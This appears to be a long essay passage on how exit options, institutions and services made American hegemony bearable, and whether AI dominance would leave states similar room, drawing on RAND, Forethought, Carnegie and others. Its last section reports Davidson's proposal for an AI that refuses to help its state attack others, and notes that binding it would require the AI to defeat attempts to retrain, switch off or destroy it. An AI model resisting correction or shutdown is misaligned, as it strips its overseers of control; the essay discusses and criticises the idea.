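The idea that a power must restrain itself if others can leave owes much to the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman distinguished exit (leaving) from voice (complaining in order to change things). A firm losing customers has to improve or go out of business. The possibility of exit can also make voice more effective. For example, a landlord repairs the boiler sooner for a tenant who has found a cheaper flat nearby.

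Hirschman later wrote that he had assumed voice takes time, effort and perhaps money, while exit generally takes none of these unless people feel loyalty. For states, exit is often harder than voice. A diplomatic protest takes little effort, while replacing an ally's army or a currency takes years. De Gaulle spent eight years asking for changes in NATO before he took France out of its command.

Leaving can also reduce a state's influence. After France left the command, the other allies adopted the strategy of flexible response that de Gaulle had opposed.

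A hegemon that fears losing other states may also prevent a state from leaving. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, observed that Ireland and East Germany reacted strongly but very differently to emigration. Ireland tried to create more jobs at home, while East Germany built a wall. Soviet leaders made a similar choice in 1956, when they tolerated some independence in Poland but invaded Hungary.

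A hegemon has reason to restrain itself only if blocking an ally's exit would cost more than restraint. If easing its terms would keep the ally for $4 billion and occupying the country would cost $20 billion, it will ease its terms. But if a coup would also keep the ally and cost $1 billion, it may prefer the coup. Guatemala was in roughly this position in 1954, when the CIA needed only a few hundred exiles, some aircraft and a radio station to bring down its government.

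Step 3 is harder to test, because governments rarely record why they tolerate an arrangement. Their behavior when leaving becomes easier is better evidence. From 1969 any NATO member could leave the treaty with a year's notice, and France stayed. No member left when the Soviet Union collapsed, though the danger that had brought them together was gone. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, soon after Moscow stopped holding it together by force, and Hungary, a former member, chose to join NATO in 1999.

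This comparison suggests that NATO's members found American leadership bearable, and the evidence is convincing because they were free to leave. A state that stays when it could easily leave probably prefers to stay, while one that would be ruined by leaving may have no real choice. But the comparison doesn't show that the freedom to leave made American leadership bearable, since NATO's members may have stayed because they liked what they got from the alliance.

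### Institutions and services

The political scientist John Ikenberry thinks America's allies stayed because rules limited American power. A state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, go home, or build an order that they will accept. To build a lasting order, it has to calm their fear of being dominated or abandoned, and it can do this by accepting limits on its own power. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry argues that the alliances outlived the Soviet threat, when many theorists had expected them to fade, because institutions bound their members together.

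In *Crisis of the Old Order*, Ikenberry describes bargains in which the United States provided security and open markets, and the Western powers joined pacts that restrained them all. West Germany and Japan, former enemies of the United States, became the world's third- and second-largest economies. On this view, allies could live with American power because they had some say in how Washington used it.

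Institutions sometimes gave other countries a say. In 1998 the United States needed other governments' votes at the World Bank and the IMF to postpone loans to India. France kept its seat on NATO's council after leaving the alliance's military command.

But Washington also blocked Britain at the IMF in 1956, and in 2018 it withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran over the objections of three allies that had signed it. Ikenberry's account works best for rich allies on matters where Washington wanted their cooperation. The Organization of American States gave Guatemala little help, since most other members sided with Washington at Caracas.

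A formal right to say no may also give a poor country little power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) usually decides by consensus, so any member can object, but *Making Offers They Can’t Refuse* argues that this does not give weak states effective control over trade negotiations. Vrousalis (2016), in *Imperialism, Globalization and Resistance*, goes further and calls the WTO, the IMF and the World Bank largely instruments of "liberal imperialism". His view fits the blocked loan at Suez, but it fits less well with the exemption India won in 2008, when small countries such as Austria and Ireland could hold up a plan that Washington wanted.

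Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, gave a simpler reason for accepting a hegemon: it does work nobody else will. Every country benefits from a stable world economy, whether or not it helps pay to keep it stable, so small and medium-sized countries are tempted to leave the expense to others, and the work goes undone. Only a hegemon is large enough to gain from doing it alone. *Hegemonic Stability Theory* quotes his conclusion that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". Two later theorists, Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner, accepted this reasoning but gave more weight to how trade affects the power of states.

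Critics questioned whether free trade is a good that benefits everyone. Some concluded that a stable world economy does not need a hegemon and might do better without one. Gowa (2011) argues in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that these critics overstate their case.

A hegemon has more leverage over a weaker state when it can deny that state a good while supplying the rest. It cannot easily stop one trading nation from benefiting from a calm world economy, but it can withhold a grain shipment, a loan or a turbine part, as Washington did. Kindleberger's account can explain why states wanted a hegemon, but not why the hegemon would refrain from exploiting their need for it.

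During the Suez crisis, the IMF loan to Britain was the kind of service Kindleberger had in mind, large enough to stop a panic, but Washington released it only after Britain had promised to leave Egypt. The allies who asked at the G7 summit in June 2026 for access to the strongest American AI models also fit his account.

### Control over power

Pettit would say these accounts explain why states were comfortable but not why they were free. He repeats in *What Is Republicanism?* (geopolitique.eu, 2024) that a slave whose master never interferes is still a slave.

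Pettit judges a power by whether the people under it control how others use it. *Making Offers They Can't Refuse* gives the example of doctors, who have great power over sick patients but need their informed consent for certain procedures. Some patients can switch hospitals if they dislike one, but a patient too ill to move still needs the right to refuse an operation.

A painful exit is a poor substitute for this kind of control. It protects a state only against demands worse than leaving, and the stronger state can do as it likes short of that. During the short tether, India could in principle have refused American wheat in any month, but that gave it no say over when the ships sailed.

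Winning a dispute does not prove that a state had control either. *Making Offers They Can't Refuse* points out that a slave may win a day's rest, or a colony may get its way on one issue, because the stronger side would rather concede than damage the relationship. This may describe New Zealand in 1985 and, in part, France in 1966.

Suez left open whether a state can dominate another merely by declining to lend its own money. The same paper argues that the power to make or withhold an offer can dominate when the weaker side urgently needs what the stronger one controls. By that standard, Washington had dominating power over Britain in November 1956, even if Pettit's own definition leaves the matter in doubt.

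Still, no weaker state had much control over Washington, so control in Pettit's sense cannot be what made the order bearable. If his standard is right, many states evidently tolerated for decades an order that did not make them free.

### When no single state is in charge

The political philosopher Cécile Laborde thinks domination can come from the structure of the world economy as well as from a particular hegemon. In a passage Enroth quotes in *On the Uses of Republican Theory*, she argues that non-domination gives strong reasons to lift people out of absolute poverty and to reduce large inequalities between states. In *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, Ronzoni (2024) develops a view she worked out with Laborde. A government may hold elections and be formally independent, yet weaken its labour laws because companies could move elsewhere. The companies often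 don't need to make threats, since the government can guess what they would do.

A state can escape a hegemon and still face pressure from investors. François Mitterrand became president of France in 1981, 15 years after de Gaulle withdrew the country from NATO's command. His government nationalised banks and large industrial firms and raised the minimum wage. The trade deficit grew, money left the country, and France devalued the franc three times. In 1983 Mitterrand turned to austerity. France's own nuclear weapons did not protect it from investors selling francs.

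In *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, Jaarte notes that Pettit's theory cannot count capital flight as domination, because investors as a class are not usually an agent. Jaarte proposes a theory in which scattered groups can dominate too. On this theory, exit in Hirschman's sense protects some people at the expense of others, since investors' freedom to leave restricts the government.

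Laborde's approach fits the cases where pressure came through markets, such as the run on sterling in 1956 and Pakistan's loss of investors in 1998. It also partly fits Iran in 2018, when Washington's threat worked because European companies depended on American banks and shareholders. It explains much less about Hungary or Guatemala, where it was clear which government was responsible.

Ronzoni favours international rules that would strengthen states rather than a global republic that would replace them. These rules might include controls on the movement of capital, which would give a government some room to resist investors. But Britain had such controls in 1956, and traders still found ways to sell the pound.

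### Objections to the argument from reversibility

*Domination that will end later is still domination now.* Kádár's government executed Imre Nagy in 1958, and Hungary's free elections in 1990 could not help him. A defender can answer that a hegemon may restrain itself today because the weaker state might leave. In 1951 American officials warned against pressing Tito too hard because they feared losing the benefits of his independence. This answer is good where a state could end its dependence soon, but weak where its only hope is that the ranking of powers will change in several decades.

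A hegemon that expects to decline might still behave better in the meantime, since it may one day need the protection of the rules it wrote. This would follow from Ikenberry's view of institutions, but none of the eight cases clearly shows it happening.

*The stronger side's ability to reverse an order at will does not mean that the weaker side can reverse it.* The United States decided when to help the pound, when to sell India reactors and when to restore Anthropic's models to foreign users. These reversals show that a hegemon may change its mind, but not that the weaker side could have made it do so.

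But a stronger state sometimes lifts a measure because it has to. In July 2025 Washington lifted its restrictions on chip design software after China had held back magnets that American factories needed. A better test is whether the stronger state could have kept the measure in place without much harm to itself. Washington could not have done so with China, because it would have lost the magnets. India's case in 1998 was only partly similar, because the pressure on Washington came largely from American farmers and companies. Their lobbying helped India, but India could not count on it.

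The existing order was bearable only for some states, since France could leave and Guatemala could not. This is the strongest objection to the claim that reversibility made the order bearable, because the states with the least chance of leaving often had the most to fear. France lost some money and influence by leaving, while Guatemala's attempt ended in a coup and decades of repression.

A defender might reply that the rest are safer when some states can leave. Shoppers who compare prices keep a shop's prices down even for customers who never look elsewhere. Similarly, Washington's concern about Australia helped protect New Zealand's trade. But a hegemon worried about other states may also make an example of one. Guatemala's land reform alarmed Washington partly because neighbouring countries might copy it.

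*The Domination of States* argues that nobody can justify dominating a people in the name of protecting individuals from domination. This would rule out defending the intervention in Guatemala as a way to protect individuals from a worse fate under Communism. Even if that kind of justification were acceptable, it would fail in this case, given what the army and its allies did after 1954.

So the argument holds at most for states that the hegemon could not easily stop from leaving. Many were rich, well armed, or allied with a powerful state.

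### Two imagined hegemons

Real hegemons tend to treat a country better when it can leave, so it is hard to tell how much of the country's comfort comes from good treatment and how much from being able to leave. Two hypothetical cases separate these two effects.

In a hypothetical case, a hegemon supplies a small country with cheap fuel, medicine and military protection. It has never threatened to stop, and it respects the country's elections. But no other supplier exists, and the country could not build a substitute within a century.

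Most people there would probably find life bearable, but they would still have reason to worry about who governs the hegemon next. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that it turns harsh permanently, it will probably have done so within 35 years. The country's newspapers may also stop criticising the hegemon long before then, as a precaution. The good treatment would then partly result from concessions that nobody had asked for.

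If the small country's citizens could also vote in the hegemon's elections and sue in its courts, their position would be a little like that of Texans. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that Texas could not leave the Union on its own, but Texans help elect the federal government. People can therefore live securely under a power they cannot escape if they share control over it.

The other hegemon takes 5 percent of a weaker country's income every year and bans newspapers that complain. But a neighbour offers the same protection for nothing, and switching would cost 2 percent of a year's income. When leaving is this easy, harsh treatment rarely lasts, because a sensible government would leave within months unless the hegemon lowered its demands first.

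Leaving a hegemon is seldom easy. If it costs a country 20 percent of a year's income, the country would recover the loss after four years, but a poor country might not survive the first. Its ruler might also prefer to stay because the hegemon keeps him in power, even if staying hurts everyone else. Even when a country escapes, its people may still be badly governed, as Yugoslavia's were.

The chance to leave is therefore not enough to make an order bearable. Texas shows that it isn't always necessary either, so step 4 is false as a general claim. In the existing order, the chance to leave was one of several things that made the order bearable, along with the institutions Ikenberry describes and the services Kindleberger describes.

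Having an alternative protected states in a way that institutions and services could not. Washington could ignore an institution, as it did over Iran, or withhold a service, as it did at Suez. States without an alternative therefore depended on what the American government wanted that year, while those with one could withstand a change in American policy. An alternative was probably the best protection they had, since none of them shared control over that policy as Texans do.

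## Whether dominance through AI would leave similar room

If one state dominated AI, whether others had an alternative would depend first on whether its lead faded. Technological leads usually have faded. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and the supercomputer that the United States refused to sell India in the 1980s was slower than a modern phone. AI may be different because the leading state could use its AI to help build the next generation.

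### When a lead closes and when it grows

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, models a race between two economies. The title is RAND's term for a self-reinforcing lead in AI that leaves followers further and further behind. Both economies have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can do, but the leader's AI may be better and may do more of its economy's work.

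Both of these gaps tend to shrink, because the follower copies the leader's technology and the leader runs out of new uses for its AI while the follower is still finding them. But each gap also widens the other. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology, and people use better technology more widely.

Without temporary head starts and hardware shortages, the model reduces to two equations:

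- Yearly change in the technology gap = (*a* × deployment gap) − (*c* × technology gap)
- Yearly change in the deployment gap = (*b* × technology gap) − (*d* × deployment gap)

*a* and *b* are the strengths of the two feedbacks, and *c* and *d* are the rates at which the technology gap and the deployment gap would each shrink on their own. At the tipping point neither gap changes, so *a* times the deployment gap equals *c* times the technology gap, and *b* times the technology gap equals *d* times the deployment gap. Multiplying these equalities and cancelling the gaps gives *a* × *b* = *c* × *d*. When *a* × *b* is larger than *c* × *d*, the lead grows, even though each gap would have closed without the other.

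The table shows two cases with illustrative numbers. In both, the leader starts with AI that is twice as good and twice as widely used, the technology gap decays at a rate of 0.15 a year, and the deployment gap decays at 0.20. The model measures gaps on a logarithmic scale, so halving a gap turns a fourfold lead into a twofold one.

| | Weaker feedbacks | Stronger feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of deployment on technology (*a*) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
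| Effect of technology on deployment (*b*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product of the feedbacks | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Product of the decay rates | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Technology lead after 20 years | 1.4 times | 3.5 times |
| Deployment lead after 20 years | 1.5 times | 3.0 times |

In the long run, the gap halves about every 22 years with the weaker feedbacks and doubles about every 26 years with the stronger ones. A modest change in one feedback is enough to switch the gap from narrowing to widening, but the follower would still have decades to respond if it widened.

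A lead can grow in two other ways. If better AI speeds up AI research, the technology gap can keep widening regardless of deployment, a feedback loop researchers call an intelligence explosion. And where chips and data centres are scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on more of them, use its AI more widely and earn still more. The shortage slows the follower more than the leader.

### What the simulations can show

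Nobody knows how strong these forces would be, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months. The two economies converged in 20 to 24 percent of runs, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. A longer head start hardly changed how often the economies converged, but it made the remaining gaps more extreme.

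An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that produced a hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in another 80. The mutual feedback between technology and deployment drove it alone in only two, partly because growing deployment soon ran into hardware limits.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of inputs Sytsma chose. Sytsma let the technology gap's effect on its own growth vary evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, so about five runs in eight had an intelligence explosion built in. The upper limit depends partly on the assumption that a quarter of the speed-up from automated research would stay with the leader. Anyone who expects AI secrets to leak faster would choose a lower limit and get fewer runaway leads.

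Sytsma then tested two ways for the follower to fight back once the leader's income was five times its own. Denial restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and the supplies needed for more of it, while containment keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how many of the hundredfold gaps each strategy prevented.

| Follower's strategy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
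|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The last column comes from only about 80 runs. Starting early also helped. During an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower acted well before the leader was five times richer. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully later. But few countries could try denial, because it requires controlling something the leader needs.

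The model assumes that AI can replace people in every task, that it stays under human control, and that the strength of each force never changes. It leaves out alliances and most trade, though a follower might buy what it could not invent. Sytsma also stresses that a decisive economic advantage is a capacity to dominate, which a leader might choose not to use, though for Pettit having that capacity would be enough for domination.

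The model has only two economies, so it is a better guide to whether the ranking of powers could change than to whether a third country could end its dependence. Even if China fell steadily further behind the United States, Brazil or Kenya could still switch from American to Chinese AI, as long as the Chinese version was good enough for their needs.

### Outgrowing the world without attacking it

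*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of Forethought, describes how a leading country might come to dominate without threatening anyone. Davidson calls the argument speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

An economy eight times the size of another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. Davidson argues that AGI would change this, because a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as an economy expanded, so larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones.

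Suppose one economy produces 60 percent of the world's output and grows at 6 percent a year, while the rest of the world grows at 4 percent. If each growth rate rises in proportion to that economy's own output, the larger economy produces about 69 percent of the total after ten years and 86 percent after fifteen. Less than two years later the formula gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

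Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so a leader would need to start with more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks its lead in AI could take it past half, much as Britain's share rose during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

But no country makes everything it needs, and a leader that stopped trading would have to replace suppliers such as ASML. Davidson imagines that the loss of trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon recover. It could use that prospect to demand trade terms that kept it ahead.

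He thinks copying is a more serious obstacle. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had invented. A rival can train its AI on a stronger model's answers or take a robot apart to see how it works. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI would be most valuable if foreigners used it. Any better robots that a German factory built with its help would be in Germany.

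Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is most likely to try this against authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in Washington might also try.

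Members of such a coalition might fear their own partners, because if 51 people out of 100 outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a coalition together and that a single country's government could prevent the split by law.

His second argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet, mainly in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured much of the rest would be vastly richer. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of these resources. But even a proportional share could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that briefly had 90 percent of world output could claim 90 percent of the solar system, and its rivals could not undo that by catching up in technology.

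### How fast AI spread in 2026

In 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. The Austrian think tank oiip calls this pattern the great equaliser, at least for now. It argues that only the United States and China are in a winner-take-all race, and that other countries can get as much AI as they strategically need without building a leading model.

AI was also getting cheaper quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question.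 Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

A government that could not afford a capable system in early 2025 could therefore easily buy one by mid-2026. But both models in this example are American, and Washington could withdraw either, so lower prices do not end a government's dependence unless it also controls the model it buys.

Low prices may discourage countries from seeking that control. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that the leading models are getting cheaper at any given level of performance, which makes open models less of a threat to the companies that sell the leading ones. A hospital that can rent an excellent American model for almost nothing has little reason to run a weaker one on its own computers.

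Some users do care about control, though. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) writes that developers in Africa choose models for affordability, access and agency, while Washington focuses on having the most advanced ones.

A lag of a few months matters more for some uses than for others. Last year's model can still translate a contract or help a farmer identify a crop disease, but it may not be good enough for cyber defence. If AI research speeds up, each month of delay will put a follower further behind than it does now, so the lag in 2026 is a weak guide to a period in which AI does most of the research.

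Governments can also try to lengthen the lag. Anthropic argues that China's labs trail closely because they evade export controls and train on the outputs of American models. It thinks stopping both could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies. Anthropic would benefit from weaker competitors, but its view fits Davidson's conclusion that a leader would have to work to stay ahead. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the American opportunity to shape how AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking.

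### Substitutes and time

In the eight historical cases, states escaped or withstood a stronger state's leverage through some mix of substitutes, time, counter-leverage, the stronger state's restraint and distance from its army, and substitutes had the best record.

China is the obvious substitute for an American AI supplier. Tito survived because the United States would pay to keep Yugoslavia out of Soviet control, and competition between Washington and Beijing could give other governments a similar bargaining position. They would lose that position if one power pulled so far ahead that the other no longer had a good alternative to offer. Chinese companies already had too few chips for their own plans in 2026.

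Siding with the United States or China also creates a new dependence. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists siding with a superpower as one of four strategies for middle powers, countries such as Britain or South Korea that have some weight in world affairs but are not superpowers. The middle power gets advanced technology without paying to develop it. But Chatham House warns that it has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change, and that it may have to accept rules its own people dislike.

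Middle powers could also build a substitute together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve a meaningful choice. GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, disagreed in July 2026, writing that these countries have no coherent basis for working together. Colby's government would lose leverage if they succeeded, but his objection has some merit because they disagree about China and compete for the same American investment.

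A weaker state's time to adapt would depend largely on where its AI runs. The June 2026 cut-off took only hours because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. A country running open-weight models on its own machines would fall behind gradually. Gradual pressure helped Tito because he could find other suppliers, but if the leading state's AI were improving faster than the weaker state's, extra time might only widen the gap.

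In security, even a short lead can matter. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They named no algorithms, kept their methods secret and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the United States.

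Other governments could not respond to these particular weaknesses until someone warned them. Nothing suggests that Washington used its knowledge against anyone, and it briefed Britain, but it could decide which foreign governments learned about the weaknesses early. Such secrets may not last, though, because if these two companies could find weaknesses independently, a third probably could too.

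### Counter-leverage over the leader

A state that led in AI would still need imports, at least at first, including chips from Taiwan's TSMC and lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Ahmed and Chorev expect this sort of dependence to hinder dominance.

Chips and the machines that make them would be harder to use as leverage than China's rare earths. A car factory soon has to stop without rare-earth magnets, but a data centre can keep running on its old chips, so withholding new ones would slow a leader's growth without stopping its existing AI. If that AI was already improving itself, the threat might come too late. The leader could also use its AI to design replacements for foreign chipmaking machines.

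Taiwan and the Netherlands also depend on American protection, so either would take a large risk by cutting off the United States. In Forethought's newsletter, Davidson suggests that allies use their leverage while Washington still needs them to stay ahead of China. They would keep supplying chips and chipmaking equipment in return for continued access to the best AI. If refused, they would threaten to sell to China instead, though he admits few governments would consider this today.

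Most countries supply nothing comparable. Davidson proposes that they host secure data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access, and buy large stakes in those companies. He also thinks using more AI would help them, because companies would lose more revenue by cutting off heavy users. But a country that ran its tax office and hospitals on American models would find it harder to do without them than one that hardly used them, so wider use might leave it weaker overall.

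### Restraint

The United States showed restraint toward France in 1966, New Zealand in 1985 and India in 1998, partly because coercion would have hurt its own interests. American AI companies want foreign customers, so they have a reason to oppose cutting off other countries' access to AI, as American farmers opposed the sanctions on India. Davidson also expects the factories, workers and expertise that AI needs to remain largely outside the United States for some time. As long as they do, Washington would give up a lot of income by withholding AI.

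A leading state that came to produce most of the world's output would care less about losing foreign sales. It would also have stronger security reasons to keep its best models to itself, because a model that can find flaws in foreign networks can also find them in American ones. American presidents have spared weaker states partly on principle and partly for practical reasons, and AI could weaken the practical reasons even if the principles stayed the same.

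### Distance and nuclear weapons

New Zealand could let its American guarantee lapse because it had no hostile neighbour. Distance gives less protection against a cyberattack, which needs no ships or nearby bases. OpenAI draws a parallel with the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Its inventors built it for commercial navigation, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

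Nuclear weapons deter an invasion as long as enough of them would survive a surprise attack to strike back. France and Britain rely on submarines for this second-strike capability. Davidson recommends that middle powers maintain their second-strike capabilities, mainly for leverage in negotiations over AI.

Better AI could threaten a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons by helping an attacker find submarines, intercept missiles or break into command networks. It is unknown whether AI could do this reliably. The state leading in AI would need to be almost certain of destroying every weapon, since a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. Nuclear weapons therefore look more durable than most forms of counter-leverage, though a leading state whose economy grew faster for decades might eventually overcome them.

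Nuclear weapons would still do little against the kind of pressure in most of these cases. Britain had atomic bombs in 1956, but they didn't help when it ran short of dollars. A nuclear state that lost access to American AI could hardly threaten to destroy Washington in response, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. France's nuclear weapons would help it refuse an ultimatum backed by force, but they wouldn't help it get a better AI model.

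### Carnegie's four scenarios

Which of these protections mattered most would depend on the kind of AI progress. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) sorts the possibilities by how fast the best AI improves and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. The last column of the table applies what the historical cases suggest about substitutes and time to these possibilities.

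| Carnegie's scenario | Progress | Gap | A state cut off from the best AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Loses a lot quickly, with no good substitute |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Has a poor substitute, but time to improve it |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Has a good substitute, but must keep replacing it |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Loses little |

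Only the Chokepoint World scenario resembles the future that critics of an AI hegemon fear. In it, huge amounts of computing power produce dramatic gains, labs learn to stop rivals from training on their models' answers, and American export controls keep Chinese developers short of chips. Models with powerful military and cyber abilities give Washington the means and a motive to restrict access. Allies might lobby for special treatment, but the public would lose access to the strongest models.

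Anton Leicht, another Carnegie fellow, argued in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed that, unless they prepare, countries outside the United States and China would bear all the risks of AI and get almost none of the benefits.

Late 2026 looked more like fast progress with a small gap, although the gap mattered more in cyber defence. The pace of progress and the size of the gap can also move together, as Winter-Levy and his colleagues note, because progress that depends on enormous computing power would favour whoever already has the most of it.

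Governments have to choose a strategy before they know which scenario they will face. Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend looking for a position in the supply chain that the leaders cannot easily do without, because it would be useful in almost every future and most useful in the worst ones. They point to Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. That investment took decades to produce the leverage Taiwan has now, so a country starting today might finish too late if AI progress is fast.

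### AI that refuses to crush other states

In case leverage fails, Davidson further proposes that middle powers first ask the leader to pause or slow its AI development. They would also demand that any superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, refuse to help the leader attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Under these terms, the United States could still grow much richer than everyone else.

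Davidson thinks Washington might accept, because it would give up an option it does not much want. In return, other countries would cooperate economically and have no reason to attack its data centres.

But a later president who wanted to break the promise could retrain the AI, switch it off, build a more powerful one without the restriction or send troops to destroy its computers. For the promise to be binding, the AI would have to be able to defeat all these attempts, so the United States would have to give it lasting political and military power. Davidson expects many Americans to find that insane. He thinks it could happen only gradually, as people handed over more control with no clear moment when they lost the ability to take it back.

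Other countries would also struggle to check that the promise was real. Inspectors might confirm how a company had trained its model, but they would also need to know whether any group of people and other AIs could overpower the model. Davidson compares judging this to predicting who would win a civil war.

Even a perfectly reliable AI of this kind would not give other states non-domination in Pettit's sense. They would depend on a machine that nobody could overrule instead of on the goodwill of an American president. If its designers had misjudged what counted as interference, no government could correct the mistake. Supporters could answer that a fixed and public rule is still better than a president's changing wishes, an argument close to Lovett's view of arbitrary power.

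The basic version of the proposal also leaves the leader free to withhold help. Washington could obey a ban on attacking Britain and still refuse it a loan, as it did at Suez, or a better AI model. Davidson suggests a broader version in which the AI would also guarantee other countries equal access to the best systems. That would address their dependence on the leader, but the leader would have to give up much more.

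Davidson also describes a cruder way to enforce a bargain, in which allies that supplied chips would get the means to destroy American data centres if Washington later cut them off. Both sides would then be in the position of Schmidt's two gunslingers, and a trade dispute or a false alarm could turn into a war. Davidson recognises that a world with several strong powers may be more prone to war and to reckless AI races.

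Middle powers, like the followers in Sytsma's simulations, would have less influence the longer they waited, so Davidson wants them to begin with smaller demands. They could ask Washington to disclose the instructions that govern powerful AI in the US government, and insist that military AI comply with international law.
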